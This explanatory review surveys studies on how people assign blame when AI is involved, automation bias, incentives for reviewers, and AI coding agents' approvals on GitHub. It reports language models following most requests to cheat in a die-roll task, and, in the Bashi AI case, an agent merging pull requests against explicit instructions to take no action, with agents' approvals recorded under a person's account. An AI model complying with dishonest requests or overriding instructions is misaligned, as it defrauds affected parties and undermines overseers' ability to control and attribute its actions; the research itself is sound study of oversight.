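In the American sample, the AI's agreement added about 0.4 points to the doctor's rating whichever dose the doctor gave, slightly more than the 0.3 points added by keeping to standard care. Both effects are modest, and the effect of the AI's agreement is about a quarter of the typical spread between individual answers. Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall, but when the AI recommended standard care, they too rated rejecting its advice as less reasonable than accepting it (5.31 against 6.03). The pattern therefore isn't limited to people who know little about the work.

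Suppose the payments company had also used an AI reviewer that flagged the repeated payment requests, and the engineer had approved the change anyway. On this evidence, the warning would count heavily against her, even if the tool raised dozens of false alarms a day. The inquiry would blame her less if it also saw the false-alarm rate.

### Dividing responsibility with a machine

The mock jurors in these medical studies could judge only the doctor, not the hospital that bought the AI, the company that made it, or whoever set the time allowed for each scan.

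In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to divide responsibility between two teammates. They ran four vignette studies, with 1,801 participants in total, about a team that processes bank loans. An internal investigation finds the team at fault, for example for discriminating against applicants, but nothing shows which member made the mistake. Some participants read about an employee working with a human colleague, and others about an employee working with an AI system. Participants divided responsibility using a slider, where 100 meant that the employee was entirely responsible. In some studies they imagined being that employee, and in others they judged someone else.

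| Study | People | Whom participants judged | Human's share with an AI teammate | Human's share with a human teammate | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Themselves | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | An employee | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | An employee | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Themselves | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4, observer | 601 in both versions | An employee called Jo | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
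| 4, participant | | Themselves | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The effect size *d* is the gap divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Nyilasy and colleagues summarise the gaps as 7 to 14 points, although the largest gap between the averages in their detailed results is 13.

Only Study 2 and half of Study 4 (about 900 people) measure how observers blame others. The rest measure self-blame, which also matters because an engineer who already feels responsible may not think to mention the quota at the inquiry.

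Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by *perceived autonomy*, or how free each teammate seems to make its own choices. People see an AI system as working within limits that others have set, so they treat the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden the decision. In Study 2, participants also rated the two teammates' relative autonomy, and the human seemed much freer beside an AI than beside a human colleague. A statistical analysis attributed 5.3 points of the 12.2-point average gap to this difference. The effect did not depend on two other proposed explanations, which were how much of a mind people thought the AI had and whether working with an AI threatened their sense of worth.

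The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have justified that judgment by rating the human as more autonomous. The researchers never varied autonomy directly. They also did not preregister the studies by publicly committing to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. That leaves more room for chance findings, though it is somewhat reassuring that four studies found gaps in the same direction.

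The slider was another problem because every point a participant withheld from the AI went to the employee, even if the participant thought no worse of the employee. Someone who believed that a machine can't be responsible for anything would have had to give the employee all 100 points. Participants couldn't blame the bank or say that part of the responsibility belonged to nobody.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 199 US participants. Each read two of four stories, such as one in which an AI system deletes a business's files. They divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company providing it, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them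 to divide the fault again.

When the AI was removed from the list of parties to blame, some of its share went to the user, the victim or both in 73% of the answers that had blamed it. Their shares would not have changed if the company providing the AI had taken on all of its blame. Much of this shift is arithmetic, because removing one party raises the percentages of all the others. After allowing for that, 27% of the answers still moved extra blame to the user or victim. One participant had given the AI 15% of the blame. After it was removed, the victim's share rose from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%, while the company's fell from 40% to 30%.

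Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of these people may just have changed their minds. The 27% is also based on few answers (26 of 95). Still, the result shows that blame placed on a machine doesn't automatically pass to the company behind it.

### Fines and rewards with real money

Blaming someone on a slider costs nothing. Some experimenters have therefore let people pay to punish, or decide how much another participant takes home.

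The best evidence that a machine can protect the person who uses it comes from an earlier laboratory experiment, *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022). In it, 149 people at a German university solved picture puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine a stranger's payment. For some the substitute was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that erred as often as the people in the room. The stranger could raise or lower the chooser's earnings by up to €4, and stated in advance what they would do after each possible result.

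People who delegated to an algorithm that failed received an average reward of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for people whose own answers failed (p = 0.041). Delegating to a person made almost no difference (€0.83 compared with €0.73, p = 0.56). After good results, delegators received about the same rewards as people who used their own answers. Strangers were generous on average even after a failure, so most of the "punishment" was a smaller reward.

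Feier and colleagues tested the two groups separately but didn't test whether the gap was larger with a machine than with a person. A rough calculation from their published figures puts the difference between the two gaps at about €0.35, with a p-value near 0.2. The experiment therefore gives reason to suspect that machines shield delegators better than people do, but doesn't establish it.

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, ran a larger, preregistered test with 633 US adults. These participants judged people who could either keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to an environmental cause. Some of the people being judged had first read advice, written by an AI or by a person, to be selfish or generous. Participants could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice, and each point spent took three from the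 person being punished.

Participants spent 5.4 points on average to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.3 points when the person had followed selfish advice from an AI, and about the same when the advice came from a human. When the person had ignored generous advice, they spent 6.0 points if it came from an AI and 6.2 if it came from a human. The gap between those last two figures could easily be chance. The similar punishment for ignoring either adviser makes it more likely that Bernstein's jurors would also have been harsh on a radiologist who overruled a colleague, although selfishness is a different offence from a medical mistake.

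In *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), one participant entrusts a risky investment to another, who can make the decision or leave it to an algorithm. The first then rewards or penalises the second, either before or after learning how the investment turned out. Knowing the result strongly affected the rewards and penalties, whether the person or the algorithm had chosen. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*, judging a decision by how it turned out even when luck played a large part.

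People can also penalize a delegator when nothing has gone wrong. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), a paper from the Dutch pensions research network Netspar, uses a modified trust game, in which one player lends money and the other decides whether to repay it. Borrowers repaid less often when the lender had delegated the lending decision, and least often when the lender had delegated it to an algorithm, although the monetary incentives were the same. They attributed this to the lender's lack of effort and involvement. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that people also cooperated less across five games when they knew that the other player's decision came from ChatGPT.

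A borrower who doesn't repay may feel less obligation to the lender without thinking the lender did anything wrong, so the Netspar result is more about gratitude than blame. It could still matter to a business that automates its dealings with customers, and it means that people don't always treat someone more kindly for delegating to a machine.

### Why the results differ

The use of real money explains some of the disagreement between experiments. Leib and colleagues collected both responsibility ratings and real-money punishments from the same people, who rated selfish decision-makers as more responsible after AI advice than after human advice but punished them equally. The ratings used a slider between the decision-maker and the adviser, so assigning more responsibility to one meant assigning less to the other, as in the bank studies. These results suggest that the bank studies may overstate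 how much more an employee would suffer for working with an AI. But money can't explain all of the disagreement, because the experiments that used it also produced conflicting results.

The human's role seems to matter more. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told roughly 160 people in the UK and US about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated how much the user and the AI were each to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, so blaming one more didn't require blaming the other less. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the user's blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. These ratings barely changed when the AI chose the goal as well.

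So people blame a user less when the machine chose how to do the job, which fits the leniency towards delegators found in Germany. The comparison is imperfect because the user intended a crime only in the first version. People also judge humans and machines differently in the same role. When Carro and Lagnado had the AI give the instruction and the human carry it out, participants consistently saw the human as the greater cause of the harm.

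Blame may depend most on what observers know about the mistake. In the German experiment they knew that the algorithm's answer was wrong, and in the hacking story they knew that the AI chose the crime. In both, they judged the human less harshly. In the bank studies nobody knew who had erred, and observers suspected the human. In the radiology cases where the AI was right, the radiologist's error was plain, and the AI's success made it look worse. The case where both missed the bleed fits less well, since the AI's error was visible but did not clearly reduce the blame on the radiologist. But reading the scan was still the radiologist's job, whereas a delegator has handed the job over.

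This is an explanation after the fact. None of these experiments varied only how clear the fault was while keeping the human's role and the method of judging the same. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest a related test and think their effect might reverse if the AI had broad authority or the human had to follow a fixed procedure.

If the explanation is right, observers would judge the manager and the engineer differently. The manager resembles the delegator, who can say that the machine chose how to do the job. The engineer resembles the radiologist, because checking was her job and her approval is on record. No experiment described here had observers choose between two such people in the same story. The closest is another of Carro and Lagnado's studies, which added the AI's developer. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm and the user as less of a cause than before, while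 their view of the AI hardly changed. Telling an inquiry about the manager might likewise reduce the blame on the engineer.

### From vignettes to juries and managers

Mock jurors read a short account alone and answer within minutes, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts, watch witnesses under questioning and argue with one another before they decide. Penn State notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court, so the few that reach a jury are unlikely to be typical, and only court records can show how those end. The 75% and 53% in the follow-up study are therefore not a radiologist's chances of losing a lawsuit. The difference between them is more reliable than either figure because random assignment rules out most other explanations for it, but it could be smaller or larger in a real trial.

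Medical vignettes also begin after the harm. Tacconelli and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on both how a jury would judge an injury and how often injuries occur. A doctor who overrules a poor AI system might look worse to a jury in the rare case that goes wrong but still face fewer lawsuits overall.

People's stated reasons should also be interpreted carefully. Nguyen and colleagues told some participants about legal rules under which a small change in the percentages of fault can decide who pays. One such rule may make a company liable for all the damages once it bears at least 51% of the fault. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, citing an assumption about the company's promises that was not in the story. Only 10 of 258 answers under such rules crossed a threshold like this, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Participants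 who crossed one and gave a reason discussed the facts of the case and did not mention the money.

Managers differ even more from these participants. An online volunteer has nothing to lose by answering honestly, but a manager who investigates the double charges may find that his own quota contributed to them. He also knows the engineer, has to keep the team working, and can dismiss her or withhold a bonus. None of the experiments measured decisions like these.

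A vignette also gives participants the facts about what the AI found and what the human did. At the payments company, somebody would have to go looking for the quota. An experiment could measure how much less people blame the engineer once they know about the quota, but not how often anyone at a real company would find out about it.

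## Experiments on people who delegate to AI or review its work

In the payments case, the manager decides what to ask for and the engineer decides how closely to check it, both before anyone can blame them. Researchers have put participants in similar positions. In some experiments, people can hand a task or a moral decision to a machine, and researchers test whether they then behave worse. In others, people check a machine's work, and researchers vary how accountable the checkers are or how much they earn for being right.

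### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants see the result of a die roll and report it, over ten rolls. They earn one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents for a 6. Nobody else sees the die, so they can lie without risk.

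In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report for them. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine.

| Who reported | What the participant had to do | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | 95% |
| A machine given rules | State which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
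| A machine given examples | Choose training data in which the reports were honest, sometimes inflated or always 6 | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who cheats by writing rules has to specify that a 2 should be reported as a 6, while someone using the dial only has to set it towards profit and the machine generates the false report. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can avoid seeing themselves as cheats. The researchers hadn't expected the drop from 95% to 75% under explicit rules, and this argument doesn't explain it.

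The dial had seven settings, which gave people more room to be slightly dishonest than a choice between three datasets did. This may partly explain the gap between 50% and 15%, although the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead.

In a second study, 801 people took the same test, but those offered a machine could choose to report for themselves instead. About half delegated, regardless of how they had to instruct the machine, and they were about as dishonest as the delegators in the first study. The researchers had expected more people to delegate when the method was vaguer. People apparently took advantage of vagueness when they had it but didn't seek it out.

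The manager's quota is more like the dial than the rules, because he asks for speed and never tells anyone to skip a check. But a participant who turns the dial towards profit knows that the extra money comes from false reports, whereas the manager may sincerely think ten minutes is enough. The die-roll participants also had no penalty to pass on to anyone else, so their behaviour shows how delegation affects conscience, which is separate from the moral hazard in the economic models.

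Köbis and colleagues then compared machines with human agents. They asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both, and paid 975 others to act as the human agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines (p = 0.12). Four language models carried out about 95% of the requests for full cheating, and about 60% in a second task, where cheating meant hiding income from a tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out only 25% to 40% of such requests, although refusing cost them money.

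The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, released in 2023 or 2024, so these rates may not hold for current systems. Warnings reduced the cheating. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions, but this is hard to do at scale because somebody has to write a ban for each task.

The difference in obedience matters because a subordinate's refusal is a check on a manager. An AI agent may follow a manager's instruction to merge untested payment code when a human engineer might have objected.

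The dial experiments had no human agents, so they couldn't show whether people also give vague, greedy instructions to other people. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) had 600 people tell either a person or an AI how much to prioritize profit over accuracy, in a version of the die task where cheating could cost a charity money. People made more unethical requests of the AI than of other people, and the charity lost more when they delegated to the AI.

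Another 300 people saw the instructions and could pay to flag one, which cancelled the instructor's gain and benefited the charity instead. They were more likely to flag worse requests, regardless of whether a person or an AI had received them. Because the worst requests mostly went to the AI, observers flagged requests to the AI more often, which fully offset the extra harm from using AI.

Purcell and colleagues conclude that organisations should protect whistleblowers. But their observers had two advantages that the engineer lacks. They could read the instruction itself, while the quota appears nowhere in the pull request. They also paid a small, known cost, whereas an employee who reports a manager may lose their job.

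### Handing over a hard choice

People also delegate when they have nothing to gain financially. In *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), participants chose between two real donations: $5 for a mosquito net for one child, or $7 for vitamin supplements for seven children. The experimenters paid out one choice in ten. Some participants could pass the decision to an AI instead of choosing, and others could pass it to another participant. Those who passed it on would never learn the result.

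Across two experiments with 5,639 people, participants delegated to the AI more often than to a person. In the first, which mostly involved students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and about 7% to a person. In the second, which used broader German and American samples, 28% delegated to the AI and 18% to a person.

Hüholt and Szech think people wanted to be rid of the responsibility and persuaded themselves to trust the AI. They tested this by making the donation hypothetical for some participants. When the donation was real, more people delegated to the AI (30%, against 26% when it was hypothetical) and fewer delegated to a person (16% against 21%). People who could delegate to the AI also rated its moral ability higher when the donation was real (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). Among people who could delegate to a person instead of the AI, the rating of AI was 2.47 either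 way.

Because participants were randomly assigned, differences in prior opinions probably don't explain the shift in ratings, but the shift is small. The overall preference for AI may simply reflect a belief that a computer judges charities better than a random stranger. When Hüholt and Szech asked the first group for reasons, 44% of those who chose the AI said it would decide better, compared with 4% of those who chose a person. Only 19% of those who chose the AI mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 44% of those who chose a person. These answers don't rule out self-persuasion, since people who had talked themselves into trusting the AI would also say that it decides better.

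The manager, too, may sincerely believe that the agent is good enough for payment code, partly because he wants to use it.

Some people will accept a much longer session to involve an AI. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025), participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. About 35% chose the longer session, in which ChatGPT carried out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code, and they gave significantly less than the others. People with generous dispositions were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which counts against the explanation that those who chose it gave less because they were meaner to begin with. Tontrup and Sprigman suggest that generous people feel worse about keeping money and so have more to gain from sharing the responsibility.

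### Missing what the machine misses

Research on reviewers began with studies of cockpits and control rooms. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, Skitka measured it in 80 students who flew simulated flights. They had to steer, watch a map and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid made mistakes but the gauges were always right.

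The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them although the gauges showed otherwise. The students apparently looked at the gauges less often when they had the aid. Too much faith in it doesn't seem to explain the errors, because they thought it was about 81% reliable when it was really 94% reliable.

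Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it. People can miss more of a machine's errors and still do better overall with the machine. If the payments company counted only the bugs its engineers missed, it could wrongly conclude that they would do better without the agent.

Later work has found automation bias with modern AI too, including in medical diagnosis, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In one experiment the report describes, 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort.

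It is less certain how far automation bias extends to people doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing their usual kind of work showed much weaker bias or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check properly. But the experts also knew more about the work, so the comparison doesn't show whether skill or incentive explains the difference.

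### Better AI and less attention

If people check less when errors are rare, improving the AI could make review worse. To test this, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés with help from AI systems of different quality. According to an account quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, the recruiters judged each applicant's mathematical ability, and the data came from an international test of adult skills. Dell'Acqua could therefore compare the recruiters' judgments with correct answers.

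Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than recruiters with the weaker AI, according to Big Think. Dell'Acqua argues that a good AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so they let it replace their judgment instead of adding to it.

Spending less effort on review can be the right choice, because in the review model the best review gets shorter as the code improves. If the defect rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the shorter review exactly offsets the improvement, so the expected loss from escaped defects stays at $40 and the company saves $92 of the engineer's time. The model therefore explains why the recruiters would spend less time, but not why their results would get worse. For their results to get worse, they must have cut their effort by more than the AI's quality justified.

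In the review model, too, motivating a reviewer gets harder. With the same fall in the defect rate, the share of the loss the engineer must bear before she uses her full ten minutes rises from about 7% to about 66%, because a careless approval now rarely causes a loss. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a similar finding by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. It adds that human inspectors miss a larger proportion of targets when targets are rare. A well-paid reviewer could therefore still miss a large proportion of the defects.

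### When the reviewer cannot do the job

Stronger incentives do not help if the task is impossible. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite Ben Green's 2022 review of oversight policies to note that oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings. They also warn that nominal review can create an illusion of human control.

The design of the job can cause this. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the term "trivial monitoring" for a set-up in which a person can only let the machine proceed or stop it. They argue that this set-up is especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to stop the machine. An engineer who can also ask for changes has more influence, but if she has only ten minutes and a quota to meet, she may have little more in practice.

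Giving reviewers better tools may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an AI agent that operates a computer. With the usual log of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that mattered. With a new display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy barely changed. A company that measured only its reviewers' speed or confidence would think the new display had worked.

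People's sense of responsibility is also a poor guide to how much control they have. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI made all six possible actions available to them, or only four, two or one. In the final emergency, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their own responsibility.

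People with a single action available felt less responsible than the rest. They were also the only group to perform better, which is unsurprising because the AI always left the correct action available until that last emergency. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, and were no more accurate. A company could therefore keep its reviewers feeling responsible by giving them two options, whether or not the reviewers could choose well between them. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

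The best reply to Green is that these failures come from badly designed oversight, which can include more than one person checking one output at a time. Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers: someone corrects individual outputs, someone else watches results over weeks and can change the system or the way people work, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. The payments company has only the person correcting outputs. Someone watching the totals could see that an engineer was approving 48 changes in an eight-hour day and get the quota lowered, even if they were no better than her at finding bugs.

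This seems right but incomplete. Skitka's experiment with students also shows that an imperfect reviewer can do better with an imperfect machine than alone. But Gaube and colleagues propose a framework without testing it, and they say researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. Until they do, a company that relies on human approval should have to show that its reviewers catch errors.

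### Raising the reviewer's stakes

The economic models predict that a reviewer with more at stake will check more carefully, if she has time and isn't already doing all she can. The early cockpit studies partly support this. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that people in a simulated cockpit who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias.

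However, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* (1998) that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable might make pilots careful, or careful pilots might simply tend to feel accountable.

Based on the models, imposed accountability might not affect pilots because they already have careers to protect. Answering to an experimenter adds little to that, whereas students start with almost nothing at stake. A small 2017 experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, fits this account. It gave 52 students an aid for telling friend from enemy in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time,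 but the difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, varied pay instead. They begin with a model of someone who can accept an AI's answer or work out her own. Let P_AI and P_H be the chances that the AI's answer and her own are right, γ her reward for a right answer, β her penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of her effort. She accepts the AI's answer when

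P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If she earns $20 for being right and loses $80 for being wrong, and the effort costs her $10, she will accept an AI that is up to ten percentage points less likely to be right than she is. If the gain and loss were ten times larger and the effort still cost $10, she would accept a gap of only one point.

In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. They could accept the AI's answer or choose their own. The researchers paid 60 people under each of three schemes.

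| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on pictures where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p for each correct answer | 51% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus 3p for any picture solved correctly without accepting the AI's answer | 13% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving a picture on which the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI. Holstein and colleagues report that the flat bonus significantly lowered overall accuracy and the targeted bonus significantly raised it, but these differences are only about a point. With 60 people in each group, gaps that small could easily be due to chance, and the researchers seem to have counted the statistical weights as extra participants in their published tests. Even the seven-point gain in the last column is uncertain for the same reason.

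Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts the problem with the flat bonus. The researchers could observe whether people chose to solve a picture but not whether they thought about it, so the bonus rewarded only the choice. Some participants chose to solve a picture and then entered the AI's answer. One wrote that if the AI agreed with them, they would "take the additional bonus payment". Similarly, a company that paid engineers for each comment on a pull request could expect many comments, but not necessarily careful reviews.

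Paying for accuracy alone doesn't reliably help either. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a bonus for correct ratings among people who judged material with an AI's help. The bonus did not significantly raise accuracy or reduce over-reliance, although Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had found in an earlier experiment that larger rewards did reduce over-reliance. The bonus may have had no significant effect because the cases the AI got wrong were harder for people too, so the raters may have been willing to try harder but unable to do better.

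Higher stakes can also change which mistakes people make. From 2006, professional tennis players could challenge line calls, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye then showed on the stadium screen where the ball had landed. Here the machine was checking the human, but as with the engineer, others could later show that the officials' judgment was wrong. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026) compared the officials' initial calls in 109 men's matches without challenges and 589 with them, all of which Hawk-Eye had tracked.

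After a wrong "in" call, play continued, and a successful challenge usually settled the point. A wrong "out" call stopped the rally, and the umpire had to decide whether to replay the point or award it, which could start another argument. Once players could challenge, officials called more close balls in. For balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls landing up to 20 mm inside it, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

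There was no sign that officials relaxed because the machine would catch their mistakes. Their error rate on balls landing within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, though this could be chance. The fall was larger for shots other than serves, at 2.3 percentage points, but this evidence is also only suggestive. These shots travel more slowly than serves, so paying attention can help an official more.

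Tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only events they observed both with and without challenges, the shift in errors was smaller and no longer statistically clear. But within matches, officials also leaned away from the mistake they had just made after a public reversal, more strongly if it was a wrong "out" call. Almog and colleagues add that later research on baseball's 2026 challenge system found similar shifts.

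In the review model, a heavy penalty for bad approvals similarly shifts the engineer's mistakes towards rejecting sound changes. With the model's figures, the company gains from rejecting a change only if it has more than about a 4% chance of being defective. Before review, each of the agent's changes has a 2% chance.

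## Records and surveys of software teams

Researchers running an experiment know what each participant saw, did and earned, but after a failure at a real company, investigators have only whatever the software logged and people remember. GitHub, a website where many teams store and review their code, logs every approval and merge, so researchers can count how often people review AI-written changes. Other researchers have asked developers what they check and who they think is responsible.

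### The approvals at Bashi AI

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports on twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London start-up whose software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. Manji is the firm's technical lead and manages its two other engineers. The firm was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company protects its clients' data. Under the audit standard, a company should authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way, but it does not have to involve a second person. Bashi AI nevertheless chose to require that someone other than the author approve each change, and that an automated test pass, before the change could enter the main code.

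The lead ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at once. Some wrote changes, one reviewed the engineers' changes and submitted approvals, and another merged changes. None had a GitHub account of its own, so they all used the lead's. The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji associates 657 of them (84%) with agents because they either carried an agent's mark or came from the lead's account without one.

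The team enforced the approval rule without interruption from 3 October. Between then and the end of the study, it merged 263 changes into the main code, excluding a bot's routine updates. All 263 had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. Some other merges during the twelve weeks fell outside the rule.

| Account that opened the change | Account whose approval it rested on | Merges |
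|---|---|---|
| The lead's, used by agents | An engineer's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| An engineer's, with an agent's mark | The lead's, used by an agent | 57 |
| An engineer's, with no mark | The lead's, used by an agent | 14 |

The last two rows cover the 71 merges (27%) whose only approval was one an agent had submitted through the lead's account. An agent had also worked on the change in 57 of them. An auditor looking at GitHub would see an engineer's work and the technical lead's approval, as the rule required. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached the live product.

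GitHub records which account approved a change, which version of the code it approved, and when. Manji made some of these decisions personally and had an agent pass them on, and left others to agents with instructions to review critically, but GitHub's entry is the same in both cases. The agents' transcripts show that an agent issued the approval command, but not who decided that it should. Manji kept no separate notes and can't reconstruct the decisions now. Nobody can establish who decided on any of these 71 changes, so it would be wrong to say that no human considered them.

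In August, an agent merged two pull requests despite explicit instructions to report and take no action. Because the agents worked through people's accounts, the log shows a person merging them, although the agent made the decision.

By Holmström's informativeness principle, such an approval is also poor evidence of care, because the entry would be the same whether the lead had studied the code or never opened it. In the last three weeks of the study, agents issued 88 approval commands through the lead's account, and 57 of those ran a script that approved a change once all its tests had passed.

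If one of the 71 changes had given a lender a wrong figure, an inquiry would have found the lead's name on the approval. That seems fair, since the lead chose the agents and decided how much to leave to them. The 185 merges in the first row are closer to the payments case, because the manager's agents produced the work but the engineers' names are on the approvals. The engineers had a much lighter load, with a median of 6.5 approvals on each day that an engineer approved anything, compared with 48 in the payments case.

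The engineers' approvals don't prove that a person read the change carefully either. Manji couldn't see transcripts from their machines, but asked them privately how they review. One rated the statement that they had read and understood every changed line 3 out of 5, and the other rated it 4. The first uses agents to read the change, run the tests and draft the review, then checks the agents' findings and decides what to post. Reapproving a change after an update that didn't alter it took "close to zero effort". Both engineers said review had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data. In one case, the first engineer found a test that failed in three of five runs, although the official run had passed.

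Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from people. A record of who made a decision would be weak evidence if the agent could write it. These measures would show that a person approved a change, but not how carefully they read it or how much time they had.

The study covers one firm with three engineers. Its author ran the agents, manages the two people who answered the questions, and used an AI system to help analyse the data and write the paper. The study can't show how common such approvals are, but it does show that a company can satisfy a two-person rule on every merge for two weeks and still be unable to tell, for a quarter of those merges, whether a second person was involved.

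### How often people review agents' code

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed merged pull requests in public GitHub projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged changes written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, close to the share for human-written changes, which had stayed steady throughout. Agarwal and colleagues think developers were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked, then began to treat it like human-written code.

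Projects that took up agents may also differ from those that didn't. A hobbyist working alone has nobody to ask for a review, whereas a company team may require one. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of projects can matter. They looked at agent-written changes in popular public projects, and then only at projects where they also had human-written changes to compare.

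| | Agent-written, all popular projects | Agent-written, projects with both kinds | Human-written, projects with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| A human took part | 16% | 30% | 31% |

Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing agents' changes about as often as human-written ones, so the 16% does not by itself show neglect of AI-written code. The reviews themselves differed. About 26% of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on human-written changes. Of the changes that had a review, humans reviewed 8% of the agent-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones without any AI involvement.

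These figures measure visible participation, which is only loosely related to how carefully people review. Duma and colleagues had to class every pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they couldn't tell a silent approval from no review. The payments engineer's approval would count as a human review only if she had also written a comment, even just "thanks".

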